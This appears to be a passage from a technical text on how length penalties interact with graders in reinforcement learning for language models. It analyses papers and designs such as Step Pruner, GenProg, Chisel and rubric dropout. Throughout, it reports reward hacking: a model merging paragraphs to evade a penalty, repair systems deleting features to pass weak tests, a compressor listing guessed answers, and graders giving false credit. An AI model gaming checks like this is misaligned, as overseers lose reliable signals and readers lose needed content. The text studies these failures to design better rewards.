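Wu and colleagues call the outcome reward hacking, but there is a reasonable case against that description. A user who wants only the answer has to wait for every token of the trace and often pay for it. During the first 200 steps, the model deleted a great deal of text without becoming less accurate. That text was waste for this user, and the length term was meant to remove it. The later fall in accuracy does hurt the user, but it shows up in the verdict, so the designers can see it and stop training earlier.

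The case is different if people need to read the trace, such as a student learning the method or a reviewer looking for the step where an argument went wrong. Working that helps only these readers is unchecked content, so the harm to them can begin during the first 200 steps, while accuracy looks good. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and length, so their results can't show how large this harm is.

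Their own method, Step Pruner, counts reasoning steps instead of tokens, treating each paragraph as a step. Each correct rollout loses 0.01 for every paragraph it has beyond the correct rollout with the fewest paragraphs. If three correct rollouts have 4, 6 and 9 paragraphs, their rewards are 1, 0.98 and 0.95. A wrong answer gets no credit for being short, and the method skips prompts where every rollout is wrong.

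The model also exploited this paragraph count. At first it wrote fewer paragraphs and shorter responses, as intended. Later it merged separate steps into single paragraphs, so the paragraphs grew longer while the total length levelled off. Joining two paragraphs avoids a penalty of 0.01 without removing a word. When the researchers raised the penalty to 0.1 per paragraph, merging began early and the final responses were longer than with the smaller penalty. Their remedy is to stop training once responses stop getting shorter. They acknowledge that merged paragraphs can make the reasoning harder to read.

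They also compared the two ways of counting directly:

| Penalty on | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original model) | 91.8% | 4,053 | 85.6% | 508 |
| Paragraphs | 92.0% | 1,353 | 89.0% | 344 |
| Tokens | 64.2% | 598 | 66.6% | 92 |
| Both | 72.0% | 502 | 61.8% | 109 |

Counting paragraphs gave better results than counting tokens, but the penalties were not equally heavy. The researchers set them at 0.01 per paragraph and 0.001 per token, so the two would match only if paragraphs averaged ten tokens. Paragraphs are usually longer, so the token penalty was probably heavier. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the weight of the penalty as to the unit. ShorterBetter, which counts tokens, reached 90.4% on MATH-500 with 1,086 tokens in the researchers' main comparison, so a token penalty doesn't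 have to ruin accuracy if training stops in time.

The researchers also used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to classify each sentence of the traces before and after training with Step Pruner. The share of sentences that carried out calculations or advanced the solution rose, and the share that explored alternatives or checked earlier steps fell. The benchmark answers did not suffer much without the checks, but a reviewer might have found the checks useful because they show where the model was unsure.

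### Programs

The same thing happened in software long before developers trained language models to write code. Around 2010, researchers began building systems that repair programs automatically. Each system takes a program with a bug and a suite of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It then tries many edits and accepts one that makes every test pass. GenProg, one of the best known, uses a search modelled on evolution. It scores each edited program by the number of tests it passes, with no length term, and uses that score to decide which ones to keep.

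GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the 414 patches behind this claim and found that only 110 produced the right output on the tests meant to validate them. Many tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The test script for PHP, a programming language, itself ran on the patched version of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

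Of the 110 patches that actually passed, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. They either removed a statement or block of code, or made the program leave a function or stop before reaching that code. Only five patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 defects. Two related repair systems produced similar results.

Deleting features raised the score, even though no one had asked for a smaller program, because the tests were incomplete. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature and no other test used that feature, so removing it avoided the failure without causing another. One patch left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty check on the size of a number and so reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run their own code.

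Qi and colleagues noticed the deletions by reading the patches, and they wrote new tests to expose each incorrect patch. An earlier study had asked programmers to work with GenProg's patches and found them at least as easy to maintain as human-written ones. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising given that most of the patches simply remove code. Asking people whether an output is clear will not reveal what is missing from it, and may even favour outputs that leave things out.

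The researchers then repaired the test scripts, added tests for the deleted functions and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. After a second round of added tests, GenProg found no patches. The better tests stopped the exploit but did not lead to correct repairs, likely in part because the edits GenProg could make did not include correct patches for most of these defects. Closing a loophole in a reward can therefore make the score fall and stay low.

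The researchers built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to show how little the search had contributed. Its patches passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and were correct for three.

Deletion can also be the purpose. *Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents Chisel, a system that removes features users don't need, partly because unused code gives attackers more to exploit. Chisel looks for the smallest program that still passes a test script, so size is an explicit length term and passing the script is a hard condition. The pressure to delete comes from this objective, not from the reinforcement learning, which trains a model to predict which smaller programs will pass so that the search spends less time on ones that fail.

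The researchers applied Chisel to tar, a program that packs files into archives. Their script had 14 tests for the eight of tar's 97 options that they wanted to keep. It also required that the program not crash on tests of the other options, because otherwise Chisel might delete parts of an unwanted feature and leave the rest open to attack. Chisel cut the program from 13,227 statements to 538.

Chisel removed everything the script didn't protect, whether or not anyone had decided it was unnecessary. The original program had code to handle invalid archives, but the reduced program stops silently when given one. Chisel also removed a check meant to stop an archive from writing files outside the folder where the user unpacks it. This check had a known flaw that let attackers overwrite important files. Chisel happened to delete the code for overwriting existing files too, so the known attack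 no longer works, but an archive can now place new files outside the folder. Heo and colleagues found these changes by comparing the two versions of the source code, which is practical when only 538 statements remain.

They present the result as a gain in security, which it is for the known attack. But the script did not test for this kind of safety, so the outcome was partly luck. *Improving Program Debloating with 1-DU Chain Minimality*, a later work on the same problem, lists as a weakness that Chisel may bring back vulnerabilities developers had already fixed. Chisel's instructions advise users to write tests that run as much of the code they want to keep as possible.

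Coding agents are often graded by tests, and some developers, such as Cursor, also penalize effort. Deleting a failing feature will often take less effort than repairing it, so where the tests are weak, this penalty would add to the advantage that deletion already had in GenProg.

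## Deciding what the grader must check

Qi and colleagues could repair GenProg's test suites because they had read the patches and knew which functions the search had deleted. A designer can do much of this work before training starts by listing what the reader needs from a response and finding out which items can change the grader's verdict. For each item that can't, the designer either adds a check or writes down that the model may drop it.

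The grader's checklist should be based on what the reader will do with the response. In the incident summary, the grader's four facts make a good record of an outage that is over, but the engineer on the next shift also needs to know what is still broken and what will break soon. The checklist should therefore include the refunds and the Friday deadline, which a list copied from old outage reports could easily miss.

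The designer can test which items count by deleting one item at a time from a good response and scoring it again. An item counts if deleting it lowers the grader's score by more than it reduces the length penalty. In the clinical experiment, removing the key recommendation barely changed the reward.

A criterion can also pass this test and still have no effect on training. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so a criterion that all or none of them meet adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out. *RuACT* (2026), a method for reviving such criteria, calls them saturated if every rollout meets them and unreachable if none does. Stating unreachable criteria in the prompt raised the rate at which the small model Qwen3-4B met them from 1.13% to 91.25%, so the model was able to meet them but almost never did so unprompted.

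An unreachable criterion doesn't protect content from a length term, because no rollout contains that content. A saturated criterion does, since the first rollout to drop the refunds would score below the others. But it protects only the content it checks. If the criterion is "mentions refunds", the model can shorten the statement to "refunds pending" and still meet it, although the next engineer no longer learns that customers paid twice. In *RuACT*, a more fine-grained judge found differences in quality among the responses to a saturated criterion in 71% of cases.

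Some gaps are fine to leave. The designer of the incident summary might decide that the next engineer does not need to know which continent the customers were on. The grader should then stop giving points for mentioning the continent, because those points reward length nobody wants.

### The same text for two uses

Prompt compressors show how far the list depends on the use. *EffComp* shortens 30 retrieved documents for a model that has to answer one known question, and it works by keeping some sentences and discarding the rest. With τ as the compressed length divided by the original length, its reward is

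α + (1 − α)(1 − τ) if the model's answer is correct, and −(1 − α)(1 − τ) if it is wrong

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much a correct answer counts relative to compression. Everything in the documents that doesn't help with this question is unchecked content, and the designers want it gone. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, one version made the text 39.5 times shorter, and accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 34.6% for the full documents. On a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 25.0% at 19.4 times shorter, so the compressor did sometimes discard what the question needed.

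The answering model can answer some questions without the documents, and for those the best-scoring compression is an empty text. The researchers therefore removed these questions from the training data. They also removed questions the model got wrong with all the documents, since these would have trained the compressor to keep everything. *TACO-RL* (2024) likewise takes its reward from the task, and *Less Is More* (2025) scores a summary by the answer that a frozen model (one whose parameters stay fixed) gives after reading it.

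*Cmprsr* compresses a text, such as a meeting transcript, once so that people can later ask any question about it. At first, the reward depended on whether another model could answer a question from the compressed text. The compressor learned to write out many possible answers instead of compressing the transcript. It could do this without knowing the question because it only needed to know what kinds of answer the grader usually rewarded. Hiding the questions is therefore not enough to prevent this if they are predictable.

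The designers replaced this with a reward based on summaries. Another model writes a summary of the original text, and the reward measures how probable that same summary becomes when the model reads the compressed version instead:

quality = 1 / (1 − average log-probability per token of the summary)

The quality is 0.59 if the model would give each token of the summary a probability of 0.5, and 0.90 if that probability is 0.9. A list of guesses gains little under this rule, because a summary draws on the whole text. Coverage is now limited by what a summary tends to leave out, which probably includes a date that matters to one person at the meeting.

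Results on other material suggest that the training text matters a lot. *Cmprsr* trained its compressor only on meeting transcripts, which contain a lot of repetition. On GSM8K, where nearly every number in a problem affects the answer, accuracy was 72% at a target of half the original length, 46% at 30% and 13% at 10%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since no compressor can fit a short word problem into a tenth of its length. Still, it is risky to choose a compression target on one kind of text and use it on another.

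### Questions drawn from the source

A grader that starts from the response can check only what the response contains. Under the precision score Chen and colleagues used, for example, omitting a fact could never lower an answer's score. To check for omissions, the grader can start from the source instead. For the incident summary, a model could write questions from the engineers' log before seeing the summary, then check whether the summary answers them.

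Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, apply this idea to the history of an AI agent, which grows until the agent can no longer read all of it. They train a small model to replace the older part with a summary. The grader works in four steps:

1. It divides the older history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them.
2. A second model, whose parameters stay fixed, reads the summary and the visible blocks and tries to reconstruct the hidden ones.
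3. A judge gives each reconstruction one score for how much of the hidden block it recovered and another for how much of what it wrote was really there.
4. The reward is the average of the two scores' sum over the hidden blocks, minus a length penalty.

The second score discourages the guessing that spoiled *Cmprsr*'s first reward. Nobody has to write a list of important facts, and the summariser can't predict which blocks the grader will hide.

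The researchers compared agents that read the full history with agents that read summaries. In the table, CoMem is a summariser trained on the behaviour of the agent that uses it, and the untrained model is the one that *SumOne* started from.

| What the agent reads | Web search (F1 score) | Software tasks solved | Questions about past sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
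| Summary by the untrained model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summary by CoMem | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Summary by *SumOne* | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The agent lost only 0.04 on the first two tasks by reading the summaries. It lost 0.30 on the third, where the questions ask for particular details from earlier sessions. A summary that removes 89% of the text can't keep everything someone might ask about, and random checking gives no guidance about which details people will want.

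The main weakness of drawing checks from the source is that every block counts equally, so a block of irrelevant tool output is worth as much as the block in which the user stated a deadline. A second problem is that the grader leaves some blocks visible. It hides each block half the time, so it hides every copy of a fact that appears in three blocks only about one time in eight. Otherwise, the reconstructing model can copy the fact from a block it can see. The summary therefore earns less for including facts that the history repeats, although these are often important and will disappear with the rest of the history when the agent is in use. Hiding every block would avoid this second problem.

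### Checking a random part of the list

A designer who has a list can also check a random sample of its items for each response. This takes less work than checking everything, and it stops the model from learning which few items count. Suppose the grader for the incident summary has all six statements on its list, draws two at random for each response and scores the fraction that the summary contains. It draws each statement one time in three, and a drawn statement counts for half the score, so including a statement adds 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 0.17, to the score on average. At λ = 0.002, the statement's length still lowers the reward by only 0.04.

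| Version | Average verdict | Length charge | Average R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six statements | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Five statements | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Four statements | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Empty response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The summary that omits the refunds and the Friday deadline scored 0.84 with the old grader, higher than the complete summary. It now scores 0.51, which is lower than the complete summary's score.

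The number of statements the grader draws does not affect these averages, because each of the n statements on the list is worth 1/n whether the grader draws two or all of them. But a longer list makes each statement worth less. With more than 25 statements of this length, 1/n falls below 0.04 and the empty response scores highest. A designer who adds items to a list scored as a fraction therefore has to reduce λ as well.

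The number of statements drawn matters once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the summaries in a group are complete, the other half lack only the refund statement, and the grader checks the same two randomly drawn statements in every summary. One time in three, the draw includes the refund statement, and the complete summaries get an advantage of +1. Otherwise all the summaries get the same verdict, and the length term alone gives the complete ones −1. Their average advantage is −1/3, so training removes the refund statement even though keeping it gives the higher average reward.

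The designer can fix this in at least two ways. One is to have the grader draw four statements instead of two, so that it checks the refunds two times in three and the average advantage becomes +1/3. The other is to skip the division, as Cursor does, which makes the average advantage about +0.06 even with two draws. Groups in which the summaries lack several different statements are also safer, because most draws then give the summaries different verdicts and length matters less. But a model that has already learned to include nearly everything will produce many groups like the one in the example.

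Random checking covers only the items on the list. If the list still had only the four original facts, the grader would never check for the refunds or the deadline, and a summary would earn nothing for including them at any sampling rate. Drawing questions from the source log can cover both, since the log includes them, but it can't cover anything missing from the log. If the log contains no warning that Friday's expiry could cause a second outage, no question drawn from it will check whether the summary contains one.

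### When the grader gives credit by mistake

Listing an item protects it only if the grader can tell whether the response contains it. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published a study in May 2026 that separates this problem from gaps in the list. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two graders, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and re-marked the responses with a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria the grader had newly started to credit were rejected by all three panel members, weighting each criterion by its share of the rubric.

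| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, most of the new credit was false. This was hard to foresee from a test of the graders on the untrained model's responses, where GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8%. Training makes rewarded responses more frequent, including those the grader wrongly credits, so an error rate measured before training is likely to underestimate the later rate.

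The researchers acknowledge that the panel is not ground truth. Its unanimous rejections matched those of medical and science experts with an F1 score of about 80 out of 100 on a separate set of answers. Results on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, support the panel's findings on the medical runs. The model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28 with the weak grader, while it reached 0.32 and stayed there with the strong grader. The researchers also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a panel, the self-internalization gap, which they calculate from the model's own probabilities.

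Of 53,447 false credits sorted by cause, the largest group, 33%, came from criteria with two requirements where the response met only one. Another 21% went to responses that were merely on the right topic. The two-requirement criteria matter for a length term because they can leave content unchecked even though it is on the list. If a criterion reads "says that some customers paid twice and are still waiting for refunds", a grader of this kind may accept "some customers paid twice" without the part about refunds. A designer can avoid much of this by writing one criterion per fact.

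The wording of a criterion can leave the same gap even when the grader follows its instructions exactly. Under the study's grading instructions, when a criterion gives examples after a word such as "including", a response that has only some of them still passes. If a criterion asks for "unresolved problems, including the refunds and the backup certificate", a response that mentions only one of the two would therefore pass.

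### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a simple defence against false credit. At each training step they remove a random part of the rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, and score every response to a prompt on the criteria that remain. They reason that a fixed criterion is a stable target. For example, if opening every answer with a tidy bulleted list satisfies "well organised", training reinforces the list at every step on every prompt that has this criterion.

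The paper shows that dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies every average advantage by 1 − f, before division by the standard deviation, so responses keep their relative standing on average. Dropout also adds noise, and it adds more to a response whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two responses are each 0.4 ahead of their group, the first through one criterion worth 0.4 and the second through four criteria worth 0.1 each. At f = 0.5 both have an average lead of 0.2, but the standard deviation of the lead is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Noise slows learning, so a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

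They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used a stronger, more expensive judge to measure quality on other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge rose, peaked after about 200 steps and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising in the medical run. Averaged over the last third of training, the stronger judge's scores were:

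| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

With 60% of the criteria dropped, which the researchers tested only in medicine, the score was half a point below the run without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mostly slows the decline without stopping it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. These comparisons rest on one run per setting.

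Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and the designer drops each with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that chance to 50%, and it improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects at every model size. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most, did worse than no intervention, scoring 27.0% in medicine.

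Dropout only removes criteria, so it can't widen coverage, and these experiments had no length term. When there is a length term, each dropped criterion leaves its content unchecked for that step. The calculation for the incident summary applies again. In a group whose summaries differ only in one checked statement, the complete ones have an average advantage of (1 − f) − f after division by the standard deviation. This is +0.4 at f = 0.3 and zero at f = 0.5. Someone who combines rubric dropout with a length penalty should probably stay near the lower end of the range that Yang and colleagues recommend.

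### An accurate grader with an incomplete rubric

In the second half of the Scale AI study, Mahmoud and colleagues examined what happens when the grader applies the rubric well. They compared the medical model trained with the strong grader against the model it started from, using the same three frontier models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 1-to-7 scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

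Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that require the absence of something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although they carried only 8.4% of the weight. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without using any details of the case.

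The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether training a model on a more balanced rubric would remove the decline, and they ran each setting only once. The judges without a rubric also weren't neutral, because they were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a short accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against the style that the rubric had encouraged.

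Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did change the reward in *Eat Your Precision*. They treated the usual rubric score as recall, the weighted share of the criteria that a response meets, and added a precision score. To measure precision, a grader split the response into units of about one sentence and calculated the share that were both factually correct and necessary. The reward was a weighted harmonic mean of the two scores, so it was low if either score was low. On the medical test set, the model trained on the rubric score alone beat its starting model in only 10.6% of comparisons. The model trained with precision beat it in 68.0%, met about as many criteria and wrote much shorter answers. The researchers used the same judge instructions as the Scale AI study, so the same reservation applies.

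This method has a serious drawback for a designer worried about omissions, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if the sentence helps to meet a rubric criterion. Suppose the incident grader has only its original four facts and gives precision and recall equal weight. The complete summary has a recall of 1 and a precision of 4/6, for a reward of 0.8. Removing the refunds and the deadline raises both the precision and the reward to 1. The precision score therefore penalises unchecked content even with no length term. Ryu and colleagues also tested a version in which the grader judges necessity directly, which could give such sentences credit, but the graders practical to use in training agreed only moderately with stronger ones about what was necessary.

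Negative criteria are safer when they describe the omission itself. The criterion "Leaves out a problem that the log shows as unresolved" covers the refunds without anyone having to list them, provided that the grader reads the log as well as the summary. This is harder than checking for one fact, so the designer should delete such problems from good summaries and see whether the grader notices. If the scoring formula awards points for avoiding a fault, an empty summary earns credit on a criterion about a wrong date but not on one about omissions.

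### Rubrics that change during training

No list of criteria written in advance will anticipate everything a model learns to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing responses from the current model with responses from a reference model. It reports gains of up to 8% over training on a fixed rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) also adapts the rubric to the model's own responses. Ryu and colleagues describe two other systems: DR Tulu, which adds criteria for undesirable behaviour seen in rollouts, and AMARIS, which revises criteria and weights when failures recur.

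Comparison with a reference model is particularly useful for detecting deleted content. If the starting model usually mentioned the refunds and the current one doesn't, the grader can see the difference, but it must also recognise the omission as a loss. Roit and colleagues' raters preferred summaries from which training had removed details, and a language model that compares two summaries may also reward the shorter one for being concise. If the starting model never mentioned the Friday deadline, the comparison can't reveal that it is missing.

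Adding criteria also does not guarantee a better balance between including what a response should contain and leaving out what it should avoid. In experiments by Ryu and colleagues, rewards based on rubric coverage, including the one that adds criteria online, made models worse at meeting absence criteria, which specify what a response should avoid.

Each addition also has drawbacks. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves the rubric for each query separately by comparing candidate rubrics on pairs of responses, and every round adds computation. The language model that compares the responses may misjudge work whose quality it can't verify, such as complex code. The method also discourages unnecessary criteria. A length term gives designers another reason to avoid them, since each item earns less as the rubric grows but takes the same number of tokens to address.

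## Combining the length term with the verdict

Once a designer has settled what the grader checks, the next choice is the formula that joins length to the verdict. The basic formula charges every response for every token. Researchers have tried others, mostly because models trained with the basic one sometimes give up correct answers in order to be brief. With V for the verdict, L for the length in tokens and T for a target length, the main formulas are:

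- **Weighted sum:** R = V − λL
- **Gate:** R = V − λL if the response passes, and R = V if it fails
- **Product:** R = V × (1 − λL)
- **Target length:** R = V − λ × max(0, L − T)
- **Group:** R = G − λL, where G is 1 if the response meets every criterion in a group and 0 otherwise

The table shows them applied to the incident summary at λ = 0.002. A summary passes the gate if it contains all four checked facts, which also form the group.

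| Version | Sum | Gate | Product | Target of 120 | Target of 80 | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six statements | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Four checked, one unchecked | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Four checked only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Three checked only | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Empty response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

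None of these formulas scores the complete summary above the one without the refunds and the Friday deadline. A target of 120 tokens at least removes the gain from cutting those details, but a target of 80 restores it. Another option is to choose the shortest response that reaches a minimum verdict. With a minimum of 1, that is again the version with only the four checked facts, and with a minimum of 0.75, it keeps only three of them.

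The choice of formula therefore can't make up for a gap in the checklist, but it does affect how well the reward protects the content that the grader checks.

### How large the length term can be

Take a good response with verdict V and length L, and a worse one with verdict V − d and length L′. The weighted sum ranks the good response first if

d > λ(L − L′)

Two responses can't differ in length by more than L_max, the longest length allowed. The full range of the length term, λ × L_max, should therefore be smaller than d, the smallest loss of verdict that matters, so that the good response always gets the higher reward.

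For the incident summary, the range is 0.002 × 120 = 0.24 and the smallest loss is 0.25, so the rule barely holds. It fails if the model can write longer summaries. A rambling 200-token summary with all four facts scores 0.60, less than the 0.63 for a 60-token summary with three.

The rule is also necessary with a gate, because a response that fails the gate receives no length penalty. If the complete summary took 130 tokens, it would score 0.74, while a summary that failed the gate by omitting a checked fact would score 0.75.

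Training responds to average reward, so a length term can outweigh a right-or-wrong verdict even if its range is much smaller than the 1 point lost for a wrong answer. If shorter working makes a correct answer five percentage points less likely, the average reward from the verdict falls by only 0.05, which a length term with a range of 0.3 can easily outweigh. The designer should therefore set d to the smallest fall in the pass rate that would be unacceptable.

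The rule is stricter than many tasks need, because a model can rarely drop one fact and also cut all its other tokens. The rule can't protect unchecked content, because d is zero for that content.

### Charging only correct answers for length

A 2026 experiment compared the weighted sum with a gate under identical training conditions. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 rollouts. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens, the two rewards were

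sum: c − 0.3 × L/8192

correct-only: c + 0.3 × c × (1 − L/8192)

The correct-only reward gives a bonus for brevity instead of a charge for length, but the effect among correct answers is the same. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. Results on MATH-500 were:

| Reward | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness alone | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Sum | 68.0% | 561 |
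| Correct-only, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Correct-only, second run | 59.6% | 591 |

Training collapsed with the sum, and in one of the two runs with the correct-only reward. These collapses lowered the reward. Putting the benchmark results into the formula for the sum gives a reward of about 0.68 at the start, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at the end. In the collapsed correct-only run, the reward fell from about 0.97 to 0.76. These figures are rough because the training questions were different, but they suggest that the updates pushed the model past the point where shortening stopped raising the reward.

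The likely reason is that, under the sum, only length separates the rollouts in a GRPO group when they all get the same verdict. Suppose four wrong answers are 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens long. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever the size of the length weight, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Under the correct-only reward, the four answers tie and the model learns nothing from them.

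This protection covers only groups in which every answer is wrong. When every answer is correct, the advantages depend only on length under both rewards. A model that is right almost 89% of the time produces far more all-correct groups than all-wrong ones, which may be why the gate didn't always prevent a collapse.

The paper's explanation is less convincing. It argues that advantages grow without limit as the answers in a group approach the same length, but dividing by the standard deviation prevents that. The paper's own calculation for two answers gives an advantage of exactly 1, and with 16 answers the largest possible value is about 3.9.

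The paper also reports that adding even a very small length penalty for wrong answers made training collapse in all three runs that used it. But in the formula printed for those runs, the penalty shrinks as a wrong answer gets longer, so it would favour longer wrong answers. Either the runs used a different formula or they collapsed for another reason. In any case, three collapses in three runs, compared with one in two, is weak evidence.

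Other experiments still support the gate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that their training run collapsed when they used the length term from the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, which can penalise wrong answers for being long but never rewards them for being short.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, applied a length penalty only to correct answers, comparing each one's length with that of the other correct answers in its group. The penalty grows with the number of correct answers, so it is heaviest on easy problems. On four sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 39% shorter, and its average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.1%, compared with 71.3% when trained without the length term. Their method also gives less credit to whatever the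 model writes after it first reaches the right answer, so the shorter responses can't be attributed entirely to the length term.

They also raised the advantage of every correct answer to at least the smallest positive advantage in its group. In the group of three passing incident summaries, the advantages were −1.22, 0 and +1.22. With this safeguard all three would be +1.22, so the update would no longer discourage the complete summary. In a group with more varied lengths, the shortest summary could still get a larger advantage than the others, but no passing summary would get a negative one.

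### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A gate needs a clear line between passing and failing, which a reward model's score or a rubric with partial credit doesn't provide. Li and colleagues multiply the verdict by a factor that falls with length:

R = V / (1 + α × L/L̄)

Here L̄ is the average length in the group and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the length term is added to the verdict, saving a token raises the reward by the same amount whatever the verdict is. If the two are multiplied, the gain is proportional to the verdict, so a response with a verdict of 0 gains nothing by being shorter. When verdicts are only 0 or 1, length therefore affects the reward only for responses with a verdict of 1.

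This factor never reaches zero, so it protects checked facts better than a linear penalty does. If an incident summary contains only checked facts and the group's average length is held at 80 tokens, the reward for n facts is n/(4 + αn). This rises with every fact for any value of α, so the empty response can't score highest. Unchecked statements are no better protected than under the linear penalty. For the three passing summaries, whose average length is 100 tokens, α = 0.33 gives a reward of 0.72 with all six statements, 0.75 with five and 0.79 with four.

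To choose α, Li and colleagues consider a response with the best verdict in its group and the group's average length. In a short trial at the start of training, they look for the largest α at which such a response would score at least the group's average reward in 99.9% of groups. They discard groups where every response gets the top verdict, because the condition can't hold there unless all the lengths are equal.

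They call their method group relative reward rescaling. In the table below, they compare it with plain GRPO trained on the same problems and with DLER, a published model whose developers imposed a constant penalty on responses over a fixed length. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH-500 score | Tokens |
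| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 52.4 | 13,213 | 92.1 | 3,994 |
| GRPO, no length term | 57.1 | 11,079 | 92.1 | 5,006 |
| Reward rescaling | 60.1 | 7,923 | 94.0 | 1,764 |
| DLER | 49.5 | 3,272 | 93.2 | 1,650 |

Reward rescaling shortened the reasoning and scored higher than GRPO on both tests. On a programming benchmark it scored lower, 41.6 against 42.4, but used about a third fewer tokens. DLER cut the tokens on AIME by three quarters and lost about three points there, but gained a point on the easier set. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DLER beat its starting model on all four mathematics tests, so a heavy cut in length doesn't always reduce accuracy. DLER's developers trained it separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

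Li and colleagues also trained chat models with a reward model as the grader. On Arena-Hard, a set of chat prompts, plain GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled its average response from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaling, the score was 92.8 and the average length was 1,178 tokens. Rescaling worked here with a small length term. At the run's α of 0.00133, a response of twice the average length lost about 0.1% of its reward compared with an average one.

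They also tested gates in the chat setting, applying the length term only above a threshold score. Every threshold they tried gave a lower task reward than plain GRPO and shorter responses than the starting model's. They attribute this to the sudden change in reward at the threshold. The incident summary example has a similar jump under the gate. A 120-token summary with three facts scores 0.75, and one with all four scores 0.76, although the second is much more informative.

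These tests grade only final answers or overall preference. Li and colleagues themselves advise watching for excessive cuts where people rely on full reasoning traces for verification.

### A target that stops the pressure

With a target length, the model gains nothing from making a response shorter than T. For the incident summary, a target of 120 tokens gives every version with the four checked facts the same score. That would be enough if the model always wrote exactly as many tokens as it needed, but lengths vary between rollouts.

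Suppose the complete summary takes 100 tokens half the time and 140 the other half. With a target of 120, the longer version loses 0.04, so the average loss is 0.02. Dropping one unchecked statement shortens the two versions to 80 and 120 tokens and removes the loss. Cutting is therefore rewarded again, even though the target equals the average length of a complete summary. To avoid this, the target has to be at least the upper end of the usual range of lengths, which is 140 tokens here.

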